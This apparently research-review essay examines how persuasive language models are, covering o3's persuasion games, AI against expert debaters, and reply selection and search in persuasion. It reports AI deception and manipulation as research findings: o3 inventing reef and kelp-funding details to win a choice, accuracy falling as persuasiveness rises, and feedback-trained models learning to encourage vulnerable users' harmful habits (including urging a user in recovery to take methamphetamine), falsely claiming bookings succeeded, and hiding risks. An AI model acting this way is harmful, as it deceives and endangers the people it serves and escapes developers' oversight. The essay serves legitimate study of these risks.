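o3 asked fewer than one question per game when people's preferences were hidden, and it still persuaded about half of them. Part of the explanation is that people volunteer information. Somebody who asks which option is best for the environment has revealed a preference without being questioned about it. Moore and colleagues suggest that language models, which learn from mostly cooperative human conversation, may be good at using such cues and poor at dealing with a partner who offers none.

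When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its earlier favourite, while a person could also switch to the one the persuader wanted. In the role-play games, 61% of people's choices matched what the bot would have chosen, 20% were equally good alternatives and 19% were better. People essentially never chose a worse proposal, so o3 was not leading them into bad decisions as judged by their assigned preferences.

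In the third experiment, people could also change what they cared about and believe things that weren't in the game. The game's materials listed only whether a proposal would raise, lower or leave unchanged each attribute. In one conversation about ocean energy, o3 told its target that the equipment would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The person asked several sceptical questions, o3 answered with more invented details, and the person chose its proposal. This is a clear case of deception that requires almost no knowledge of the listener, since a plausible detail about reefs would reassure most people who care about the sea.

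Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have done after reading each conversation. In the role-play games with hidden preferences, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. They conclude that o3 succeeded through learned associations between kinds of messages and results, such as a habit of supplying a lot of information, rather than through a causal model of the target. If that is correct, o3 was effective in these conversations while being close to a learned persuader.

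### Does o3's failure show that it doesn't plan?

o3 reasons before it replies, so it was certainly computing something at runtime. The revealed condition also shows that this computation could be about the target. To win there, o3 had to combine the bot's preferences with its missing facts and work out which disclosures would change its choice. Moore and colleagues argue that matching facts to stated preferences is enough for this and doesn't require a causal model. Perhaps so, but this still counts as planned persuasion.

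Runtime reasoning seems to have made a large difference to this step. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had already tested several models in the same game against the bot. With preferences revealed, the reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of its games and DeepSeek-R1 about 70%, while GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't reason at length before replying, won 20% or less.

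The reasoning models mostly failed to ask questions. In the hidden condition, o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for humans, and it rarely asked about everything it needed to know. The researchers then changed the game to find out why, running 20 games for each variant. A hint that asking about preferences might help did not improve success. Showing o1-preview an example of a well-played game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%. Requiring it to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing at every turn raised its success rate to 80%, about as high as when it could see the bot's preferences from the start.

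These variants are small, but the effect is too large to ignore. A model that wins 80% of its games once the format presents asking as an option can clearly find out about a target and use the answers. It just doesn't do so by default. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing when to ask is itself part of theory of mind, because a persuader with a good model of other people would notice what it was missing. That is a fair point about human-like social understanding. For anyone worried about manipulation, though, a missing habit is much less reassuring than a missing ability, since a developer could supply the habit with a few lines of instructions. (For the models that don't reason at length, asking was not enough. Some variants made them ask far more often, and they still didn't win more.)

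Moore and colleagues suggest further explanations for o3's failure. It might reflect limits in planning over several steps or in keeping track of who knows what. The unhelpful bot may also have put o3 at a disadvantage that had nothing to do with theory of mind. GPT-4o, which interpreted each message for the bot, also made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater judged to contain a disclosure. Having only the conversation's messages in its context may also have handicapped o3. If its private reasoning did not carry over from turn to turn, it had to rebuild any plan each time.

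The comparison with the bot's hypothetical choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts only the facts a persuader discloses. A persuader who appeals to someone's values or proposes a compromise may be planning carefully and still fail this test. Human persuaders in the role-play games would also have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time with hidden preferences and never with revealed ones, even though people playing against the actual bot had shown that they could plan around a target.

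The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. In them, o3 persuaded people about as well as humans did, or better, while making little effort to find out what its targets thought. Counting the questions it asked can't show whether it also predicted their reactions from the topic and from whatever they volunteered.

### Newer models and other tests

Models appear better at planning in a different test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models create beliefs in simulated characters by arranging what the characters saw. In one task, the model must make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine several such goals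 or involve beliefs about other characters' beliefs.

GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks. On the 440 that required a false belief, it succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 33.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human participants succeeded 54.8% of the time, even though the researchers had screened out anyone who couldn't do two practice tasks. The models could reason for up to 4,096 tokens before each step, so this was fairly pure runtime planning.

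The result doesn't contradict o3's failure, because these tasks don't require the model to find out what its target thinks, which o3 found hard. The instructions specify which beliefs to create, the rules determine what each character will believe after each event, and Olivia goes wherever the model sends her. This makes the tasks similar to MindGames with the target's mind revealed. Slater and colleagues also warn that GPT-5 may have used shortcuts, since its success varied more than people's did between settings such as a hotel and a hospital.

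*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reports the same contrast in GPT-5.4. The model played repeated games of hide-and-seek, with two possible hiding places, against programs that learned from its past moves. In one small test with 54 decisions, telling GPT-5.4 what its opponent currently believed raised the share of best choices from 66.7% to 96.3%. When GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the history of the game, its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%. Writing these estimates down before predicting the opponent's next move did not reliably improve the predictions.

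Models released since then still have trouble tracking beliefs, at least when they answer without step-by-step reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them with questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks a cake is, in which each layer of belief depended on a different event. GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of one-layer questions correctly, 62% of two-layer questions and 32.5% of four-layer questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5%, 33% and 16%. People also struggled, averaging 33.3% in a small trial where they couldn't reread the stories. Most persuasion probably needs only the first layer or two, so GPT-6 Sol's errors on two-layer questions matter more here than the poor results on deeper ones.

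None of these three studies involved persuading anyone in conversation, and the two MindGames studies tested no model newer than o3. The available evidence suggests that models have become good at planning around a mind that someone has described to them, but that inferring a mind from interaction remains harder.

### AI against expert human persuaders

The strongest evidence of how persuasive current systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

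In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The researchers tried to find strong human competitors for the AI. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered a top prize of £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have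 said at any point.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points, and its lead over every group was statistically significant. The debaters' improvement after coaching was not statistically significant. None of 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the human groups.

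The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuader people already know and trust might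 do better than these experts.

The AI mostly gave people arguments and information, but they were bad at noticing when the information was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners are therefore unlikely to notice when a persuader invents details, as o3 did about the reefs.

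Hackenburg and colleagues did not set out to test whether the AI planned around each person, but their results make it unlikely that better planning explains its lead over the expert debaters. The AI responded in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds, so it had little time to compare possible messages. Its replies were also more than five times as long, and the researchers attribute most of its advantage to the amount of information it supplied. When they held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). A better understanding of the listener should still have helped the AI choose which 50 words to send, but it only matched the debaters. However, the debaters could also have been adjusting their arguments to the listener.

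## How much strength does planning during the conversation add?

The AI that beat the expert debaters seems to have won because of the amount of information it supplied, not because it deliberated. It might still have done better by comparing several replies before sending one. How much better depends on the amortization gap, which is how far a trained network's replies fall short of the best ones available.

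### Three causes of the amortization gap

For a single case $x$, such as one customer and the conversation so far, the gap is the difference between the best message's reward and the reward of the message the policy sends:

$$g_\theta(x) = \max_a r(a, x) - r(\pi_\theta(x), x)$$

Let $G_D(\theta)$ be the average of this gap over the cases $D$ that training covers. The best parameters that a network of a given size and design could have are $\theta^*$. Training usually stops somewhere worse, at $\hat\theta$, and after release the system meets a different range of cases, $D'$. The gap its users experience then splits into three parts:

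$$G_{D'}(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{G_D(\theta^*)}_{\text{limited capacity}} + \underbrace{G_D(\hat\theta) - G_D(\theta^*)}_{\text{limited training}} + \underbrace{G_{D'}(\hat\theta) - G_D(\hat\theta)}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

The alarm-selling chatbot lost sales to each of these problems in turn. Its capacity was too limited when the network could not tell anxious customers from sceptical ones, its training was too limited when the policy still picked messages at random, and it faced an unfamiliar case when customers heard that the deadline was fake. More training fixes the second problem but not the first, and it fixes the third only if it includes the new situation.

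The term "amortization gap" comes from statistical inference. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, studied networks that look at an image once and guess a compressed description of it. They compared each guess with a description optimized separately for that image. The amortization gap is the error that this optimization removed, and the approximation gap is the error that remained because the permitted descriptions were too simple. Similarly, even a perfect planner trying to persuade someone is limited to the messages it considers. The amortization gap made up about half of the total error on handwritten digits, 58% on pictures of clothing and 72% on small colour photographs. A larger network reduced it by about a sixth on the digits and a quarter on the clothing.

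Making the network larger doesn't fix every error. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network that is too flexible does worse on new cases, and that limiting its capacity can keep it from fitting its training cases too closely. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) isolates the loss on unseen images by comparing the network's results with those from optimizing afresh for each image. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) shows that a network that averages its observations loses information about their spread that no amount of training can recover.

 

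A gap between the answers given and the best available ones need not matter much in practice. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) measured this gap in policies that control simulated bodies, such as a hopping leg. The policies' actions were clearly worse than the best available, but this had only a minor effect on their final scores. The gap did more harm during training, because the policies tried fewer of the good actions.

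### Board games with and without search

Planning adds much more strength in board games, where researchers can measure the gain by running the same network with and without search. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program (DeepMind, 2017), learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses both to explore possible continuations before the program moves.

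*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Even so, it was rated just below an earlier version of AlphaGo (3,144) that used search and had beaten the European champion.

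In chess, researchers can separate shallow planning from deep planning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included three versions each of the chess programs AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. The first version plays the move its policy network rates highest. The second uses only the value network, which estimates who is winning, to score the position after each legal move, and plays the move with the best score. The third runs a tree search with 400 simulations.

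| Program | Policy network alone | One-step comparison | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Looking one step ahead produced less than a third of the total gain in both programs. The rest came from looking further.

More search keeps improving play, but each tenfold increase adds less. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess network for two and a half days and tested it with different amounts of search. The network scored 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 2,925 with 1,000. The next two tenfold increases added 189 and 137 points.

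These programs have two advantages over any persuader. They have the exact rules, so every position they search could occur in the game, and the result of every finished game is known. A persuader has to guess how people will react and rarely finds out whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Choosing among replies in conversations with people

The largest test of planning in persuasion covers planning only one reply ahead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average.

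The researchers tried two ways of making the models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that it would copy what had worked. The other was to use 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a conversation will change someone's belief. With this second method, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

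The study tested both methods, separately and together, on two open Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Selecting replies added 2.32 points to the change in people's opinions. Copying successful conversations added 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Selection raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

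Selection had a much smaller effect on models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where these models wrote 20 candidates per turn. The average effect was 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

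This counts as planned persuasion, but little of the planning may be tailored to the individual, since giving the system personal information added less than half a point on average. Most of the reward model's 2.32-point gain could have come from picking replies that would work better on almost anyone.

The experiment also compares only the weakest form of learning with the shallowest form of planning. The fine-tuned model copied old conversations. It did not try new arguments and learn from people's responses, as it would in reinforcement learning. The planner never simulated the listener's answer. So the result doesn't show that planning beats training in general. The finding on imitation may also depend on the model, since copying persuasive arguments clearly helped the model that Dalmiere and colleagues trained.

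Other comparisons suggest that training can add at least as much as this kind of selection. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size and differ mainly in their later training. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which had no human participants, reinforcement learning against a simulated listener made a 3-billion-parameter model more persuasive. The improvement carried over to two other simulated listeners not used in training, though the model still gained less than much larger ones.

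### Facts, accuracy and the source of the gain

Changing the instructions worked about as well as comparing replies and selecting one. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the models were 2.29 points more persuasive than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted much of the difference between conditions. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added to persuasion. The reward model probably also selected for other qualities that persuade people, although the rate may also differ for these models.

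More persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. Selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models, while imitation raised it by 4.9. The share was 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one, a much larger drop than selection caused, and this drop came from training. In the 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

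The false claims may not have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims than a version told to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. A system that packs in as many claims as possible may run out of true ones. If so, the loss of accuracy is a side effect of seeking persuasive replies, whether in training or during the conversation.

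### How much can the best of twelve replies add?

A short calculation shows what limits this kind of selection. Suppose that the possible replies differ in their effect on a listener, and that these effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$. A perfect scorer always picks the best of $n$ replies. On average, that reply is $e_n$ standard deviations better than a typical one, where

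$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density, and $\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other replies score below $z$. The values grow slowly:

| Number of replies | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

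Doubling the gain from 12 replies would take about 1,000 of them. A real scorer also makes mistakes. If its scores have correlation $\rho$ with the true effects, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain shrinks to

$$\text{gain} = \rho \, e_n \, \sigma$$

Selection can therefore fail because the scorer is inaccurate or because the replies are too similar. This fits the smaller gain in the companies' own models, which was 0.80 points with 20 candidates, compared with 2.32 points with 12 candidates in the other group. The extra candidates should have increased the gain by about 15%. If the scorer was equally accurate for both groups, the companies' models' replies must have varied only about 30% as much in persuasiveness as the other group's.

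Selecting each reply also moved people only slightly, by about a third of a point if the effects of the seven turns simply add up.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, show that the benefit of generating several answers depends heavily on how the best one is chosen. Five inexpensive models each attempted 100 programming tasks. With one answer per task, they solved 419 out of 500 in total. When each model wrote three programs per task and then judged which was best, only 376 submissions were correct, partly because the judging step often returned nothing. Keeping the first program in those cases raised the number to 437. Choosing from the same candidates the program that passed the most example tests raised it to 453. Persuasion has no equivalent of those tests, so a persuader has to rely on a judge that may be wrong.

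### Training the gains back into the policy

Training can try to copy the gains from selection. Suppose a company records the winning reply from every set of 12 and trains the policy until its single replies are as good as those winners. The new policy then gets the 1.63 standard deviations without any search. If the company runs best-of-12 on the new policy, the result is as good as the best of $12 \times 12 = 144$ replies from the original policy, about 2.63 standard deviations above its mean. A third round would match the best of 1,728. Each round multiplies the amount of search built into the policy by 12, while the computation needed for each conversation stays the same.

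During training, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations before each move, then adjusted its network to match the moves the search selected. The better network made the next search stronger. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) describes a similar procedure for conversation. The system writes several candidate replies, simulates a few turns of dialogue after each one, scores the results and converts them into preference data for training.

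Copying has limits. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters on 15 billion evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish, which searches. The network played at grandmaster level against people online, mostly in positions that it had never seen. In the tournament it still scored 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had taught it. (Even this network does a little planning, since it compares the predicted value of every legal move.)

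A more serious problem for persuasion is that the company would be training on a judge's predictions. AlphaGo Zero also learned from who won each game, which tended to correct mistaken evaluations. A persuader that goes through several rounds with the same reward model gets better at whatever that model rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. The company needs new conversations with people to correct those mistakes.

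A planner's advantage in strength may not last. If a planner discovers a kind of argument that works on most people, its developers can teach that argument to a system that doesn't plan. But they can't easily train that system to give a reply that works only because of something unusual in the current conversation.

### Looking several turns ahead

GDP-Zero, a 2023 system that simulates a conversation before each reply, was an early attempt to improve persuasion with deep search, which had given chess programs their largest gains. Its best result against plain ChatGPT was winning 59% of comparisons, which took 50 simulations and 740 seconds. With a different setting for how widely it explored, it won 58% with 10 simulations in 36 seconds.

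In the small study with people, Yu and colleagues also tested a third chatbot, which followed fixed strategies based on expert knowledge. Participants rated how convincing each chatbot was on a five-point scale. The planner scored 4.38, and the other two scored about 4.1. The expert-strategy chatbot scored 2.6 for manipulativeness, between the planner and plain ChatGPT. Participants said their probability of donating was 79% after talking to the planner and 73% after talking to plain ChatGPT, a difference too small to be reliable in groups of this size.

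An earlier experiment, reported in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021), measured how much two chatbots changed people's beliefs about whether British universities should charge tuition fees of £9,000. People picked their objections from a menu. One chatbot planned its replies by simulating 1,000 continuations of the conversation, using a model of what the person probably believed and cared about. The other picked a relevant counterargument at random.

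On a scale from −3 to 3, the planner moved 126 people by an average of 0.162 points and the random chatbot moved 119 people by 0.139. Only the planner's effect was statistically significant, but that doesn't show the planner was better, and the two differed by only 0.023 points. In conversations where the chatbot had answered every objection, the random one did slightly better (0.203 against 0.165). A likely reason for the weak result is the planner's model of the listener, which estimated beliefs from surveys of other people and concerns from a short personality test and some demographic questions.

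A more recent system also searches through simulated dialogue. In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025), human raters gave better scores to conversations produced with deeper search, including conversations about donating to charity. But the raters judged samples of 50 dialogues, and nobody was trying to persuade them. No experiment seems to have compared a deep planner with a persuader trained by reinforcement learning, using people as the listeners.

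### Does thinking before replying help?

Many language models can now reason privately before they answer, which could let them plan. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested whether this reasoning makes them more persuasive to other models. In one task, a model tried to talk another out of a correct answer to an exam question. Turning on the persuader's reasoning, hidden from the listener, lowered the success rate by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for a small Hunyuan model.

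The success rate rose by 21 points on average when the listener could read the thinking as well. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the thinking with other text to find out why:

| What the listener saw in addition to the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
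| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the question | 32.4% |

Most of the benefit apparently came from length and repetition, although contradictory reasoning did harm. The experiment provides little evidence about planning around a listener, because the models may have reasoned about the exam question rather than the listener. Their reasoning may even have brought up the correct answer when they were supposed to argue for a wrong one, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that such conflicting content weakened the models' arguments.

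### When should search help?

Search is most useful when a good move has no immediate benefit. Suppose the alarm-selling chatbot can't tell which kind of customer it has. Either message alone sells to 35% of customers. The chatbot could first ask a question that reveals the customer's type, but 10% of customers would find this annoying and leave. If it asks, it sells to 45% of customers, which is 90% of the 50% it would reach if it already knew each customer's type. A planner that looks two turns ahead would ask the question, but a system that scores each message by how much it moves the customer right away never would, because the question itself sells nothing.

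Human persuaders in the MindGames experiments gained from longer conversations in this way. None had succeeded after one message, but 29% had by the eighth. The language models that Moore and colleagues tested in 2025 did about equally well with one message or eight, so they gained little from the extra turns, where planning could have helped. A policy can also learn to ask first, if training rewards the result of the whole conversation.

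The advantage disappears if the planner misunderstands people. Suppose it misreads the answer to its question in a fraction $m$ of cases and then sends the wrong message. Its sales rate becomes

$$0.9 \times (0.5 - 0.3m)$$

The sales rate falls below 35% once $m$ exceeds about 0.37. A planner that estimates it will misread 10% of answers predicts a sales rate of 42% and asks the question. If it actually misreads 40%, its sales rate is 34%, slightly lower than if it had never asked.

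Longer plans are more likely to go wrong because they depend on more simulated replies. If each simulated reply has a 90% chance of being close to what the person would really say, a five-turn simulation stays realistic 59% of the time and a ten-turn simulation 35% of the time. The planner can limit these errors by planning again after every real reply, as GDP-Zero does, but its choice of the next message still depends on simulated replies.

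Searching harder can also make errors worse, because the search favours options that the scorer overrates. Suppose 12 replies are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The top-scoring reply will look 1.63 standard deviations better than average but will be no better than the others. Marino and colleagues found this problem with simulated bodies, where a stronger optimizer exploited errors in the estimated values more than a plain policy network did. They had to penalize uncertain estimates more heavily to keep training stable.

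A simulated listener can make systematic errors as well as random ones. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, model listeners changed their answers more often when random tokens accompanied an argument. A planner that tested its messages on such a listener could learn to add random tokens to messages for people, who would presumably be confused by them. Simulated listeners seem good enough for some tasks, since people preferred El and Zou's trained sales pitches about as often as the simulation had predicted. But each pitch was a single message, and a planner in a long conversation needs its simulated listener to stay accurate after every reply.

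## How precisely can a trained policy target individuals?

The alarm-selling chatbot learned to match its messages to its customers without predicting their reactions, because urgent messages kept succeeding in training with customers whose phrasing was worried. This kind of targeting only requires that people who react differently also differ in some way the network can detect, such as how they write.

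### The value of targeting

Let $r(a, x)$ be the reward that message $a$ earns from person $x$. The value of targeting is the average reward when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average reward of the best single message for everybody:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a r(a, x)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[r(a, x)\big]$$

For the alarm seller, the gain from targeting is 50% minus 35%, or 15 percentage points. If the same message is best for everybody, targeting adds nothing, however much information the system has about its audience.

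A small value can still hide a serious harm. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and tend to approve of manipulative replies, while everyone else dislikes them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Approval from other users (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Manipulates everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
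| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Targeting raises average approval by one percentage point, so a developer watching the average could easily miss that the chatbot now manipulates every vulnerable user.

Whether training produces this policy depends on whether the network can distinguish vulnerable users from the rest. If it can't, it has the same probability of manipulating everyone. The average difference in approval is then $0.02 \times 0.5 - 0.98 \times 0.6$, or about −0.58, so training removes the manipulation. If it can, its behaviour towards vulnerable users can change separately. The difference for those users is +0.5, so training favours manipulating them. The network learns this slowly because only one conversation in fifty provides any evidence, but the other 49 don't have to counteract this.

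Most real cues are unreliable. Let $q$ be the probability that a user who shows some cue is vulnerable. Manipulating everyone who shows the cue pays off if

$$0.5\,q > 0.6\,(1 - q)$$

which means that $q$ must exceed about 55%. This is a demanding condition when only 2% of users are vulnerable, because the cue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among everyone else. If 90% of vulnerable users show it, no more than about 1.5% of the others can.

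### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds such a minority. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it on the approval of simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
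|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a reservation, but the booking tool fails | To lie that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The user asks about a political topic and reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

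Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers collected 160 conversations, treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model towards the first group and away from the second. The updated model then held new conversations. The roughly 128,000 starting situations never repeated, so the model could not succeed by memorizing them. The procedure did not require the model to predict a user's reaction.

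When every user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues then trained a therapy chatbot on a mix of two kinds of user. Vulnerable users approved when the chatbot encouraged their habit, and the others approved of good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their habits while advising everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users fell.

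This kind of targeting depends on feedback from the person in the conversation. Companies usually also train models on ratings from paid annotators, but the model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate a reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, by contrast, reveal things about themselves as they talk and then rate the replies themselves.

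### How the model recognized vulnerable users

The 2% result relied on a very clear cue. Each therapy prompt included notes about the user, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote these notes and was instructed to imply that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The notes nearly labelled each user, so the condition that $q$ exceed 55% was easy to meet.

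Williams and colleagues varied the cue in follow-up experiments, in which half of the users were vulnerable:

- In one version they removed the notes but kept a clear difference between the users' messages. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes.
- In a harder version the messages barely differed. The model struggled to tell users apart after one message, but had no trouble after two.
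- In another, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages and could differ only in how they continued. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.
- In the last, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model again learned faster than it had from notes about gullibility.

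The colour experiment is the best evidence that targeting doesn't require understanding the target. A nurse's red stethoscope cover reveals nothing about her weaknesses. The model only had to learn that encouragement earned approval when red things appeared in the notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may even have slowed learning, because a safety-trained model is more careful with such users and so tries fewer harmful replies.

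The experiment with identical openings is the closest to an ordinary conversation with a stranger, and its result is less alarming when vulnerable users are rare. If the model kept the same error rates when only 2% of users were vulnerable, 7% of the people it manipulated would be vulnerable. In the invented example, training would then remove the manipulation unless the model became far more selective. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to depend on how common vulnerable users are. The experiments therefore show that a policy can target a 2% minority when the label is clear, and can learn subtler cues when half of its users are vulnerable, but they don't show that it can learn subtler cues to target a 2% minority.

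Simulation also can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, or how easily a model could identify them from their writing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic. The booking tool fails every time, and users who take a harmful action in the advice setting then have a good experience, which raises their ratings. An experiment with real users would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users rewards harmful behavior. They seem right that a small minority is enough, but the model must also be able to recognize those users.

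### What the model wrote when asked to reason

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. In one test, they gave it two prompts about Pedro, an invented restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The prompts differed only in how the notes described him. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned in the scratchpad that he needed the drug to keep his job, then urged him to take some. When they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it listed the dangers of a relapse in the scratchpad, then discouraged him from taking the drug.

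In its scratchpad, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even in a test where the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Rarely, it gave exploiting the user's vulnerability as a reason. Williams and colleagues call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of justifying what one already wants to do. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that motivated reasoning can also emerge in models that write out their reasoning during training, even when the reasoning itself isn't rewarded.

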